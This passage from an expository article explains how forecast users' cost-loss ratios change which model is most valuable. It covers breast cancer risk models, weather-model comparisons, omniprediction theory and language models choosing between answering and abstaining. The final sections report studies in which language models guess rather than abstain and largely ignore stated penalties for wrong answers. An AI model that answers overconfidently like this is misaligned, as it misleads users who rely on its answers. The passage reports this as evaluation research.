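Thornes and Stephenson compared two companies that forecast slippery roads for a city. Baldwin and Kain report in *Examining the Sensitivity of Various Performance Measures* that one company had a bias of 1.8 and the other was unbiased, with a bias of 1. The unbiased company had a better percentage of correct forecasts and a better false alarm rate, but the biased company's forecasts were worth more to the city. This doesn't show that the unbiased company's forecasts did harm, since they may still have been better than salting by the base rate alone.

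Baldwin and Kain studied the effect with a simple geometric model. They represented the area where it rained as one circle and the forecast area as another, whose centre could be in the wrong place. Enlarging the forecast circle catches more of the rain but produces more false alarms. They calculated several accuracy measures and V for different sizes and positions of the forecast circle.

Whenever the forecast circle was centred in the wrong place, users with a ratio of 0.1 got the most value from a circle larger than the actual area of rain, and users with a ratio of 0.5 from a smaller one. None of the accuracy measures reflected what the users at 0.5 needed, so a forecaster who chose the circle with the best accuracy score would have made it too large for them and, in some cases, too small for the users at 0.1.

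These results depend on the forecaster giving only a "yes" or a "no". With probabilities, each user could in effect choose the size of the circle. The breast cancer study shows that the ranking of models that give probabilities can also change when the users change.

### Breast cancer risk and the choice of a treatment threshold

Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk of breast cancer is high enough to justify its side effects. They disagree about the threshold. An older standard put it at 1.66%, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends 3%, and the literature often uses 2%. These thresholds act as cost-loss ratios, so most users of a risk model for this decision have ratios in a narrow range, from about 1.66% to 3%.

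Flores and colleagues compared four models on data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium. Two were logistic models from earlier research, and one of these included breast density. The other two used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The researchers trained one XGBoost model in the usual way and modified the other to use an internal decision threshold of 2% during training. They calculated the usual scores and bounded scores, which count only users with ratios between 1.66% and 3%. Lower is better for every score in the table except the AUC.

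| | Logistic, without density | Logistic, with density | Standard XGBoost | XGBoost tuned to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AUC** | 0.601 | 0.606 | 0.574 | 0.591 |
| **Brier score** | 0.0263 | 0.0263 | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
| **Log loss** | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.155 | 0.193 |
| **Bounded log loss** | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |
| **Bounded Brier score** | 0.000662 | 0.000662 | 0.000662 | 0.000545 |

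The tuned model has the worst Brier score and the worst log loss by a wide margin. But it is the best over the treatment range, where its bounded log loss is about 20% lower than the other three models'. Flores and colleagues plotted the models' losses at each threshold and found that the tuned model's loss rises steeply at higher ratios. Those ratios dominate the ordinary scores, but no doctor would use them to decide on tamoxifen. Moderate changes to the ends of the range didn't alter the ranking.

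A hospital that chose by log loss would pick the standard XGBoost model, and its patients would get less value than they would from the tuned model. The study doesn't report how either model compares with treating everyone or treating nobody, so it doesn't directly show harm.

The published figures suggest, however, that at least some doctors in the treatment range would have done better to treat every patient than to follow a standard model. This holds if the bounded scores are totals over the range instead of averages, as they appear to be because they are so small. On that scale, treating everyone would have a bounded Brier score of at most 0.03² − 0.0166², or 0.00062, whatever the base rate, while the three standard models scored a worse 0.00066. For log loss, treating everyone would score at most 0.0137, compared with 0.0153 for the standard models. The tuned model avoids this problem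 on average, since it beats treating everyone on both scores at any plausible base rate.

Three models with different AUCs have the same bounded scores to three significant figures, so they probably lead to almost identical treatment decisions in this range.

The lymph node surgery example gives clearer evidence of harm. The specific test had the best Brier score, but its V at a threshold of 5% is about −1.4.

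The simulation that Flores and colleagues reran also included several risk models that ranked patients equally well (AUC 0.75) but gave probabilities that were too high or too low. The model that severely underestimated risk had a better Brier score (0.18) than the one that overestimated it (0.20). At the 5% threshold, the overestimating model was about as good as treating everyone, while the severely underestimating model had a net benefit of only 0.09. A doctor who chose the underestimating model for its Brier score would have left many diseased patients untreated.

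### Decision calibration and the cost gap

The medical examples compare what users pay. One can also ask whether a model correctly predicts what they will pay. Zhao and colleagues introduced the term "decision calibration" for this in 2021. A model is decision-calibrated for a user if the expense the user expects when choosing the cheapest action, based on the model's probabilities, matches the expense that follows. The difference between the two is the cost gap:

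Cost gap = |expected cost − observed cost|

Ordinary calibration requires predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies everywhere, while decision calibration requires only that a particular user's expected losses be correct. It therefore allows errors in the probabilities that don't affect those losses.

The institution facing closure by snow shows how a cost gap arises. Over 1,000 forecasts from model C, it expected to pay $2.2 million, which is $1.6 million for protection plus 0.6 closures at $1 million each. Its observed cost was $7.6 million, so the cost gap is $5.4 million. With model B it always protects, so it has no cost gap.

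A cost gap can make a user's budget wrong without making any decision worse. A user with a ratio of 0.5 and the same potential loss of $1 million would also have a gap of $5.4 million with model C, but would take the same actions as with model B and get the same V of 0.30.

### Frost, heat and wind forecasts

Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, used decision calibration to compare two weather models with similar overall scores: ECMWF's conventional numerical model, the IFS, and ArchesWeatherGen (Arches), an AI model that generates an ensemble from patterns in past weather. The researchers tested each model's 50-member ensemble forecasts for 2021, up to 15 days ahead.

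They couldn't find published cost functions for weather-dependent decisions, so they designed some and simulated users who always take the action with the lowest expected cost. In the frost task, a farmer chooses whether to protect plants that die at or below a threshold temperature, which ranged from −4°C to 4°C. Plants were safe at 3°C or more above the threshold, and damage increased gradually as the temperature fell from there to the threshold.

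The researchers also varied the cost of unnecessary protection relative to that of a missed frost. Their cost ratio r is the weight on missed frosts, so it corresponds roughly to 1 − α. For example, an r of 0.6 is like a cost-loss ratio of 0.4.

For temperature, the two models had similar continuous ranked probability scores. Arches was slightly worse 7 and 10 days ahead. At 15 days there was little to choose between them, but the costs to farmers differed:

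- For hardy plants with low threshold temperatures, using Arches cost up to 15% less than using the IFS ensemble, and its cost gap was up to 19% smaller.
- For sensitive plants with higher thresholds, using Arches cost up to 11% more, and its cost gap was up to 15% larger.

A farmer needs the forecast to be accurate near the temperatures at which the best action changes. Those temperatures depend on the crop, so the model that is better for one farmer can be worse for a neighbour who grows a different crop. An overall score also counts errors on mild days, when nobody would protect against frost, so a model can score well because it is accurate on those days, despite its errors near the threshold.

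A model whose forecasts are consistently too warm or too cold can help users who benefit from errors in that direction. Raeth and Ludwig think this bias wasn't the main cause of the differences, because they found no systematic bias at the ranges where the differences were largest. The differences also remained when missed frosts and unnecessary protection were equally costly.

The heat task applied the same design to authorities deciding whether to protect vulnerable people, with thresholds from 30°C to 38°C. Overall scores were again similar. At 10 days ahead and high thresholds, Arches had costs up to 9% lower and cost gaps up to 18% smaller. Its advantage was greater in the Mediterranean than in central Europe. At a threshold of 36°C, the choice of model made no difference in many parts of central Europe, because it never got hot enough for either model's forecasts to trigger protection.

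The wind-power task gave a different result. A wind farm operator promises to deliver a certain amount of power and is paid more for promising more, but has to cover any shortfall by buying expensive power elsewhere. The operator could choose from ten levels of output or switch the turbines off. Raeth and Ludwig tried three levels of penalty for shortfalls. The differences between the models were small throughout, and Arches had slightly lower costs.

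Raeth and Ludwig suggest that this is because the operator's decisions depend on the whole range of wind speeds, and errors cost a similar amount everywhere in that range. The task therefore tests much the same thing as an overall score, so the two tend to agree. A frost or heat threshold tests only one part of the distribution. The explanation is plausible and fits the theory of scores as averages over users, but they present it as a conjecture and didn't test it separately.

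Even here the agreement wasn't perfect. One day ahead, the most important range for selling wind power, the IFS ensemble had slightly better overall scores, but Arches had the smaller cost gap when the penalty for shortfalls was highest. The IFS forecasts slightly overestimated wind speeds at that range, which would lead an operator to promise too much power.

The observed costs are more reliable evidence than the cost gaps. Raeth and Ludwig averaged the absolute gap between expected and actual cost for each forecast, so even perfect calibration wouldn't bring the average to zero. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and the user correctly leaves it unprotected. The user expects to pay 0.1L but ends up paying either L or nothing, so the average gap is 0.18L. A model that wrongly gave a probability of zero would have an average gap of only 0.1L. This measure can therefore favour overconfident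 models, and Arches's ensembles were somewhat too narrow. A model can't lower the average observed cost by misstating the probabilities.

The percentages are also the largest differences among many simulated tasks in a single year. The researchers judged the IFS against ECMWF's analysis and Arches against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, so some of the difference in costs may come from using different records.

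The study compares the two models only with each other, so it shows that some users get less value from one of them, but not that either does harm. Harm is possible at 15 days, when forecasts are often little better than the base rate. In the frost task, the costs include only what a farmer pays beyond what they would pay with perfect foresight. If a farmer's V with the IFS ensemble was below about 0.10, an 11% increase in those costs from switching to Arches would push V below zero. That farmer would be better off ignoring Arches, even though it scored about as well overall as the IFS ensemble at 15 days.

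## Training one predictor for many loss functions

Some users of model A would go from saving money to losing it if the provider switched to model D. Developers could avoid this by training one model that serves every user almost as well as a model built for that user alone. Computer scientists call a predictor with this kind of guarantee an omnipredictor.

### The definition

*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of training one predictor for many loss functions. Developers normally train a model to minimise one loss function, but they may not know how people will use the model. For example, a wrong prediction about an infectious disease matters much more if someone wants to work in a nursing home than if they want to go for a walk. Future treatments may also have costs that nobody can foresee.

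Adjusting a finished model doesn't always make it suitable for a user with different stakes. In one example, each case has two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and the probability of the event is x₁/(x₁ + x₂). A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.5 should protect when x₁ is greater than x₂, and a user with a ratio of 0.1 should protect when x₁ is greater than x₂/9. These rules weight the measurements differently, so if a model scores cases by x₁ − x₂ for the first user, changing the threshold on that score can't produce the second user's rule.

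The definition of an omnipredictor has four parts:

- A family of loss functions describes the users that the guarantee covers.
- A comparison class contains the rules that the predictor has to compete with, such as every rule that compares a weighted sum of the measurements with a threshold.
- An error ε sets how far the predictor may fall short of the best rule.
- A post-processing step, k, turns each stated probability into the user's cheapest action. For a cost-loss user, it is the action rule.

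Write p(x) for the probability stated in case x, y for the outcome, and c for a rule in the comparison class. The predictor is an omnipredictor if, for every loss function ℓ in the family:

average of ℓ(k(p(x)), y) ≤ (lowest average of ℓ(c(x), y) over all rules c) + ε

The left side is a user's average loss from acting on the predictor. The right side is the average loss the same user would have with the rule in the class that is best for them, plus ε. The predictor has to be the same for every user, even though the best rule can differ from user to user.

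The true probabilities satisfy this inequality for all users with ε = 0, but learning them can take far too much data. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) cites a standard result which implies that halving the error can take about 4,000 times as many cases when each case has ten measurements. An omnipredictor is easier to learn because it only has to perform as well as the rules in the comparison class.

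The guarantee therefore depends on the comparison class. If the class includes "always protect" and "never protect", no user in the family can do worse than the no-model policy by more than ε. If it also includes the model that the provider wants to replace, no user can lose more than ε from the switch. Switching from model A to model D cost the user with a ratio of 0.05 and a $100 loss an extra $2.45 per case. An omnipredictor with ε = 0.01 and model A in its comparison class could cost this user at most $1 more per case than model A, and even then it would be cheaper than always protecting.

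### How calibration and accuracy produce the guarantee

*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) explains the guarantee with a hypothetical simulation in which the predictor is right by construction. The simulation keeps the real cases but draws a new outcome for each one, using the predictor's probability. If the predictor gives an event a 10% chance, the event happens in the simulation one time in ten on average.

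In the simulation, nothing can be cheaper on average than acting on the predictor, because its probabilities are the true ones. The same is nearly true in the real world if two conditions hold:

- Acting on the predictor costs the same with simulated and real outcomes, to within ε.
- Following any rule in the comparison class costs the same with simulated and real outcomes, to within ε.

Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, give the argument in a short form, which amounts to three steps:

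1. The real expense of acting on the predictor is at most its simulated expense plus ε.
2. Its simulated expense is at most the simulated expense of any rule c.
3. The simulated expense of c is at most its real expense plus ε.

Together, these steps show that a user pays at most 2ε more than with the best rule in the class.

For cost-loss users, both conditions concern the number of events in unprotected cases. Spending on protection doesn't depend on whether the event happens, so only the losses in unprotected cases can differ between the simulation and the real world. The number of events should be close to the sum of the stated probabilities in the cases where the stated probability is at or below α, and calibration ensures this. The same should be true in the cases that each rule in the comparison class leaves unprotected, a condition known as multiaccuracy.

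The training algorithm alternates between enforcing the two conditions. Suppose some rule leaves 200 cases unprotected, and the stated probabilities in those cases add up to 6 events, but 10 happened. The algorithm raises the probabilities in those cases. Because this change may spoil the calibration, the algorithm recalibrates the predictor and then looks for another rule with a wrong count. Each correction brings the predictor closer to the true probabilities in squared error, so the process must end. If the rules in the class output only yes or no, the resulting guarantee covers every bounded loss function, including those of all cost-loss users with the same potential loss.

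The original 2021 method relied on multicalibration, which requires calibration within each of many overlapping groups of cases. That method takes more computation, and its guarantee covers only convex loss functions. Okoroafor and colleagues showed that even ordinary calibration is more than users need. Ordinary calibration counts the error at every stated probability, even when the errors offset one another, but a cost-loss user needs only the predicted total number of events to be right across all forecasts below their own cost-loss ratio.

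### How much data an omnipredictor needs

The weaker condition greatly reduces the amount of data needed. According to Okoroafor and colleagues, the number of past cases the 2022 method needs grows as 1/ε¹⁰, while training for a single loss function needs about 1/ε². For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 10 billion cases compared with 100. Their own method needs about 1/ε², so serving a very broad family of users takes hardly more data than serving one.

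Their predictor is randomised, however, so two identical patients could receive different probabilities. Fixing the random choices in advance can make it badly calibrated. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common kinds of case, one in which the event never happens and one in which it always does. A predictor gives the first kind a probability of 1/3 two-thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the second kind. It is perfectly calibrated, but if each kind is always given just one of the two probabilities, the average calibration error is at least 1/6.

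Noarov and Roth solve this by limiting the random choices according to how often each kind of case appears in the data. For common cases, the algorithm can choose only probabilities close to the observed frequency, so fixing the choice does little harm. It can choose from a wider range for rare cases, but each has little effect on the total. The resulting predictor gives the same answer every time and still needs only about 1/ε² cases.

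Gibbs and Tibshirani had already achieved this for proper scoring rules, with a method well suited to cost-loss users. Each proper score is a weighted mixture of cost-loss users' losses, so the largest omniprediction error over all proper scores equals the largest error over cost-loss users. Developers can therefore train a separate yes-or-no rule for each of many cost-loss ratios and combine the rules into one predictor. Gibbs and Tibshirani intend the method for weather and epidemic forecasts, and for language models that state the chance that an answer contains an error.

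The separate rules can contradict each other. In one simulated example, the best linear rule for a ratio of 0.75 recommends protecting in some cases where the best linear rule for 0.35 recommends not protecting. No probability can be both above 0.75 and below 0.35, so the algorithm checks how often the event happened in those cases. The true chance of the event in those cases is 30%, so with enough data the algorithm will follow the rule for 0.35.

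The same study tested several methods on forecasts of whether a Walmart store would sell at least one unit of a product on a given day. Each method combined the forecasts of 43 competitors in a forecasting contest. The method that alternates between calibration and multiaccuracy had the largest errors and did worse than choosing the best competitor. The newer methods did better. The lowest ratio in the version with 16 ratios was about 0.03, so that version didn't test users with a ratio of 0.01.

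*Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to many groups of cases. An intensive-care doctor and an insurer may have different loss functions and care about different patients. For each combination of loss function and group, a panpredictor does nearly as well as the best rule for that combination. The allowed error is ε divided by the square root of the group's share of all cases, so it is 10ε for a group with 1% of the patients.

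The data requirement rises steeply when there are more than two possible outcomes. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) gives a method that needs about 1/ε⁴ cases for three outcomes and 1/ε⁵ for four. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the complexity of the comparison class.

| Guarantee | Cases needed | Source |
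|---|---|---|
| **One loss function** | 1/ε² | Okoroafor and colleagues |
| **Omnipredictor, randomised** | 1/ε² | Okoroafor and colleagues |
| **Omnipredictor for proper scores, not randomised** | 1/ε² | Gibbs and Tibshirani |
| **Panpredictor, randomised** | 1/ε² | Balakrishnan and colleagues |
| **Panpredictor, not randomised** | 1/ε³ | Balakrishnan and colleagues |
| **Omnipredictor or panpredictor, not randomised** | 1/ε² | Noarov and Roth |
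| **Omnipredictor for k outcomes** | 1/ε^(k+1) | Hu and colleagues |

### Forecasts made one after another

These results assume that future cases resemble past ones. A stricter version of the problem drops this assumption. The forecaster makes T forecasts in sequence, learns each outcome before the next forecast, and must do well on any sequence of outcomes. Researchers measure the forecaster's regret, which is how much a user's total loss exceeds the total loss under the best rule in the comparison class. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per forecast shrinks towards zero.

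Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, prove that no forecaster can guarantee low regret for all bounded proper losses at once, even if the comparison class contains only two linear rules. For any forecasting method, some sequence of T cases and some loss function give a regret of at least T/12. The proof uses loss functions that jump at a threshold, just as a cost-loss user's expense jumps when the stated probability crosses α.

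A forecaster can still avoid harming users. Earlier work shows that it can keep regret to about √T for all bounded proper losses when the comparison class contains only constant probabilities. That class includes always protecting and never protecting, which amount to always forecasting 1 or 0. The forecaster can also keep regret to about √T for richer classes if it knows a finite list of the users' ratios in advance.

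Liu and colleagues also show that regret need only grow as T^(1/3) for all "mixable" proper losses, and that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. A loss function is mixable with constant β if, for any weighted collection of forecasts, there is a single probability whose exp(−β × loss) is at least the collection's weighted average, whichever outcome occurs. The Brier score and log loss are mixable, but the loss function of a single cost-loss user isn't.

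### How simple the predictor can be

Earlier work built omnipredictors from about 1/ε² components, each based on one weighted sum of the measurements. In *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores*, Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues (2026) prove that one weighted sum is enough for a yes-or-no event, as long as a suitable increasing curve converts it into a probability. For K outcomes and d measurements, the worst case requires d or K − 1 weighted sums, whichever is smaller.

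This result covers a family of smooth loss functions that includes those used in linear and logistic regression. It doesn't extend to every cost-loss user. In the example with x₁/(x₁ + x₂), the users at 0.5 and 0.1 need different weighted sums, so a predictor based on only one of those sums can't match the best linear rule for both users.

### Omnipredictors that are wrong on average

An omnipredictor can meet its guarantee for users' decisions even when its probabilities are badly wrong. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) proves that an omnipredictor doesn't have to be calibrated, or even get the overall frequency of the event right.

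Suppose an event happens in half of all cases, in a pattern too complex for any rule in the comparison class to detect. A predictor that always gives 50% is then an omnipredictor. A second predictor gives 100% in the cases where the event will happen and 50% in the rest. Its predictions are never further from the outcome than the first predictor's, so no user's expected loss can be higher, and it is also an omnipredictor. But it gives an average probability of 75% to an event that happens half the time, and the event never happens in the cases where it gives 50%.

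A user with a ratio of 0.6 makes perfect decisions with this predictor but overestimates what they will cost. With a $100 loss, the user expects an average cost of $55 per case, $30 for protection and $25 for unprotected losses. The actual average is $30. Decision calibration rules out this kind of gap between expected and actual cost.

A stronger guarantee, loss outcome indistinguishability, requires the simulation to closely match the true difference in expense between acting on the predictor and following each rule in the comparison class. Casacuberta and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, this guarantee does require forms of both calibration and multiaccuracy. Users who need reliable budgets as well as good decisions should therefore ask for a stronger guarantee than omniprediction.

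### What the guarantee gives an extreme user

The error ε is the same for every user, but users differ in how much they can save. For a user with a ratio of 0.01 and a potential loss of 1, always protecting costs 0.01 per case, so even perfect foresight saves less than 0.01. With ε = 0.02, the guarantee does not ensure any saving for this user, because the no-model policy is already within 0.02 of perfect foresight.

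The guarantee also allows serious harm. If the event happens in 3% of cases and the predictor always gives it a probability of zero, this user would never protect and would lose an average of 0.03 per case instead of 0.01, an increase of exactly 0.02. For the institution facing closure by snow, an ε of 0.02 is $20,000 per forecast, five times the $4,000 cost of protection.

The table shows how quickly the problem grows as the ratio falls. It assumes that the base rate equals the user's ratio, where the possible saving is greatest. The last column uses the 1/ε² rule to estimate how much more data a developer would need than at a ratio of 0.5 to limit the lost value to the same fraction of the possible saving.

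| Cost-loss ratio | Largest possible saving | Relative economic value that ε = 0.02 can remove | Data needed, relative to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.25 | 0.08 | 1 |
| **0.1** | 0.09 | 0.22 | 8 |
| **0.01** | 0.0099 | 2.0 | 640 |
| **0.004** | 0.0040 | 5.0 | 3,900 |

Even with a small ε, a model may have a negative V for some users. The overconfident model C satisfies the definition with ε = 0.0054 if the comparison class contains only the two no-model policies, but its V is −1.00 for the institution, whose ratio is 0.004.

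Low-ratio users need an error that shrinks with the amount they can save. Multiplying their losses by 100 before training doesn't achieve this, because the bounds assume losses of limited size and larger losses would require correspondingly more data. Panprediction varies the allowed error with the size of the group of cases, not with the user's stakes.

Liu and colleagues' bound for mixable losses comes closer. It is proportional to 1/β, which depends on the loss function. A single cost-loss user's loss function isn't mixable, but the average loss function of a group of users with evenly spread cost-loss ratios α is. For such a group, 1/β is the largest α(1 − α) in the group, divided by the width of the group's range of ratios.

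The value of 1/β is about 1.5 for users with ratios from 0.005 to 0.015 and 25 for users with ratios from 0.495 to 0.505. The bound is therefore about 17 times tighter for the low-ratio group, whose members' maximum savings are about 25 times smaller. The bound thus scales nearly in proportion to what is at stake, but it applies only to the group's average, so an individual at 0.01 could still do badly.

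### Equally accurate models that recommend different actions

Two omnipredictors can lead the same user to different actions in the same case. In the example with the undetectable pattern, a user with a ratio of 0.6 would never protect if they used the predictor that always gives 50%, but would protect half the time if they used the revised one. Models with almost the same accuracy can also disagree, and a user who has two such models needs some way to choose between them.

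One approach is to adjust the models until their probabilities agree. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (Du, Ngo and Wu, 2024) shows that this can make decisions worse. The table gives a version of the paper's example with two equally common kinds of case.

| | Actual frequency | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First kind of case** | 0% | 45% | 55% |
| **Second kind of case** | 100% | 35% | 45% |
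| **Brier score** | – | 0.3125 | 0.3025 |

Model 1's probabilities are ten percentage points lower than model 2's everywhere. The event happens in half of all cases, which matches model 2's average probability, while model 1's average is 40%. Reconcile, an earlier algorithm, would therefore raise model 1's probabilities by ten points, making the two models identical and improving model 1's Brier score.

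A user can pay $50 for protection against a $100 loss. With the original model 1, this user never buys protection and the average cost is $50 per case, the same as with no model. After the adjustment, the user buys protection only in cases where the event never happens, and the average cost rises to $75. V falls from 0 to −1, even though the models now agree and model 1 has become more accurate.

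Du and colleagues propose an algorithm, ReDCal, that also checks the predictions separately for each action. For each loss function on a list, it takes the cases in which the user would choose a given action and compares the predicted probabilities with how often the event happened. In the example, the reconciled models give 55% in the cases where the user protects, but the event never happens there. Correcting the predictions to 0% in those cases and from 45% to 100% in the others would lead the user to the right action every time.

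In experiments, including one on image classification, the models adjusted by ReDCal recommended the same action in almost every case and led to lower losses than existing methods. The algorithm's guarantee covers only the loss functions on the list, so a developer who leaves out low-ratio users can't assume the reconciled models are safe for them.

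## Language models that can answer or abstain

A language model usually answers in words, without a probability unless the user asks for one. But it can also abstain, so in principle it could apply each user's threshold itself. The user would state how bad a mistake would be, and the model would abstain more often for users with more to lose. Several studies from 2026 test whether models do this, and most of the models tested adjust too little or hardly at all.

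### Abstaining as protection

The cost-loss model applies if we treat "the answer would be wrong" as the event and abstaining as protection. If a user values a correct answer at +1, an abstention at 0 and a wrong answer at −λ, then an abstention is worth 1 less to the user than a correct answer, and a wrong answer is worth 1 + λ less.

| | Answer would be wrong | Answer would be right |
|---|---|---|
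| **Abstain** | 1 | 1 |
| **Answer** | 1 + λ | 0 |

The cost of protection is C = 1 and the loss is L = 1 + λ, so the cost-loss ratio is α = 1/(1 + λ). By the action rule, the model should abstain when the chance of a wrong answer exceeds α. It should therefore answer when the chance of being correct is above 1 − α, which is the user's confidence threshold t:

t = 1 − α = λ/(1 + λ)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (λ) | Cost-loss ratio (α) | Confidence threshold (t) |
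|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 0 |
| **1** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **3** | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| **9** | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| **249** | 0.004 | 0.996 |

Users with low cost-loss ratios have high thresholds. The last row has the same ratio as the institution facing closure by snow, and a user with that ratio should accept an answer only if it is at least 99.6% likely to be right.

Most language-model benchmarks report accuracy and give an abstention the same score as a wrong answer, which means λ = 0. Accuracy here counts only users with a ratio of 1, for whom a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, whereas for weather forecasts it counted only users with a ratio of 0.5.

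For questions with two possible answers, a threshold t of 0.5 or lower never justifies abstaining, because the likelier answer is right at least half the time. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) proves a matching result about learning from examples. Up to t = 0.5, the option to abstain doesn't reduce the worst-case expected loss of the best learner. Above that, it can reduce the loss by a factor of at most 1/(2(1 − t)), which is 5 at t = 0.9. By contrast, the best available answer to an obscure open-ended question may have only a 10% chance of being right, so even a user with a threshold of 0.2 may prefer an abstention.

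### Two possible baselines

Model E is an invented language model that answers every question and gets 70% right, so over 100 questions it scores 70 − 30λ. Not using the model scores 0. A user with perfect foresight would accept only the 70 right answers and score 70.

| Threshold | Penalty (λ) | Model E's score | V, against not using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 1 | 40 | 0.57 |
| **0.7** | 2.33 | 0 | 0 |
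| **0.9** | 9 | −200 | −2.9 |

A model that never abstains breaks even for users whose threshold equals its accuracy. Anyone with a higher threshold is better off without it.

The table uses always abstaining as the baseline, rather than the better of always and never protecting. Never protecting here means accepting every answer, which requires a model. Always abstaining is therefore the right baseline for deciding whether to use a model at all.

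The better of the two fixed policies is still a useful baseline for the narrower purpose of measuring what the model's abstentions add. Suppose model F gives the same answers as model E but abstains on 30 questions, 20 of which it would have got wrong. It gives 60 right answers and 10 wrong ones.

| Threshold | Model E, against not using it | Model F, against not using it | Model F, against the better fixed policy |
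|---|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 0.82 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| **0.5** | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| **0.75** | −0.29 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| **0.9** | −2.86 | −0.43 | −0.43 |

A user with a threshold of 0.3 gains a lot from model F but would gain slightly more if it answered every question. A user with a threshold of 0.9 shouldn't use it, because only 86% of its answers are right. At a threshold of 0.5, most of model F's value of 0.71 comes from its knowledge rather than from good judgement about when to abstain, since model E gets 0.57 without any such judgement.

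### Stating the threshold in the prompt

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who guess in exams because a blank answer earns nothing. If a benchmark gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining, however small the chance of being right. Developers who select models by such scores will tend to choose ones that guess.

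Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026. It includes an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-mini** | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| **o4-mini** | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

Per 100 questions, o4-mini gives 4.6 more right answers than GPT-5-mini and 56 more wrong ones. It has the higher accuracy, but it is the better choice only for users whose penalty for a wrong answer is below 4.6/56, which corresponds to a threshold below about 0.08. At a threshold of 0.5, o4-mini scores −56 points per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5.

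Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. The model then has the information it needs to choose between guessing and abstaining. They give two forms of the rule:

| | Right | Abstain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Error penalty** | 1 | 0 | −t/(1 − t) |
| **Abstention reward** | 1 | t | 0 |

At a threshold t of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points under the error penalty, while an abstention earns 0.75 points under the abstention reward. Subtracting t from each abstention-reward score and dividing by 1 − t gives the error-penalty score. Under both rules, answering is therefore worthwhile exactly when the chance of being right exceeds t.

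A rule stated in the prompt can change which model looks better. When the prompt told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% of questions unanswered and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was lower in the first test because it abstained more often, not because it was less able to answer the questions.

### Four frontier models

Kalai and colleagues then tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, with stated thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The table gives average scores per question under the error-penalty form. The last column divides the score at threshold 0.5 by the model's accuracy when the prompt rules out abstaining, which gives the relative economic value.

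| | Score at 0.5, rule not stated | Score at 0.5, rule stated | Accuracy when told to answer | V at 0.5, against not using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| **GPT-5** | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| **Grok 4** | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

Stating the rule helped all four models at this threshold. Gemini 3 Pro gained the least, and its high V comes mostly from its knowledge. Accepting every answer from a model that is right 71% of the time would score about 0.42. Against that baseline, Gemini's abstentions give a V of only 0.14.

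At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four models scored below zero, so a user with either threshold would have done better to ignore them. Kalai and colleagues report that abstention rose with the threshold in every case but one, but the models still answered too many questions incorrectly. To break even at 0.9, a model has to be right on 90% of the questions it answers.

The system had the model answer each question twice and abstained if a further query flagged the two answers as inconsistent. At a threshold of 0.5, this check raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. Without a stated rule, the same check lowered Gemini's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject a change that benefits users with a threshold of 0.5.

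The researchers used default settings and didn't equalise costs, so the results aren't a fair ranking of the four models. They ran the queries in February 2026, and newer models may respond better. They also note that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so even a model that follows stated thresholds perfectly would have to judge the stakes of most real requests itself.

### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

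In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt from 0.1 to 100, which corresponds to thresholds from 0.09 to 0.99. Their test, RiskEval, uses questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields). They let the model answer or abstain on each question and also asked it to state its confidence.

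Raising the penalty hardly changed how often models abstained. They kept answering almost everything, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where they were usually wrong. Their stated confidence didn't change much either. Telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

The researchers then decided for the models whether to answer or abstain, accepting only answers whose stated confidence was above the correct threshold. The table shows some of the results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The scores adjust for the size of the penalty, and always abstaining would score 0.

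| | Average stated confidence | Score, model's own decisions | Score, outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 0.51 | −0.69 | −0.004 |
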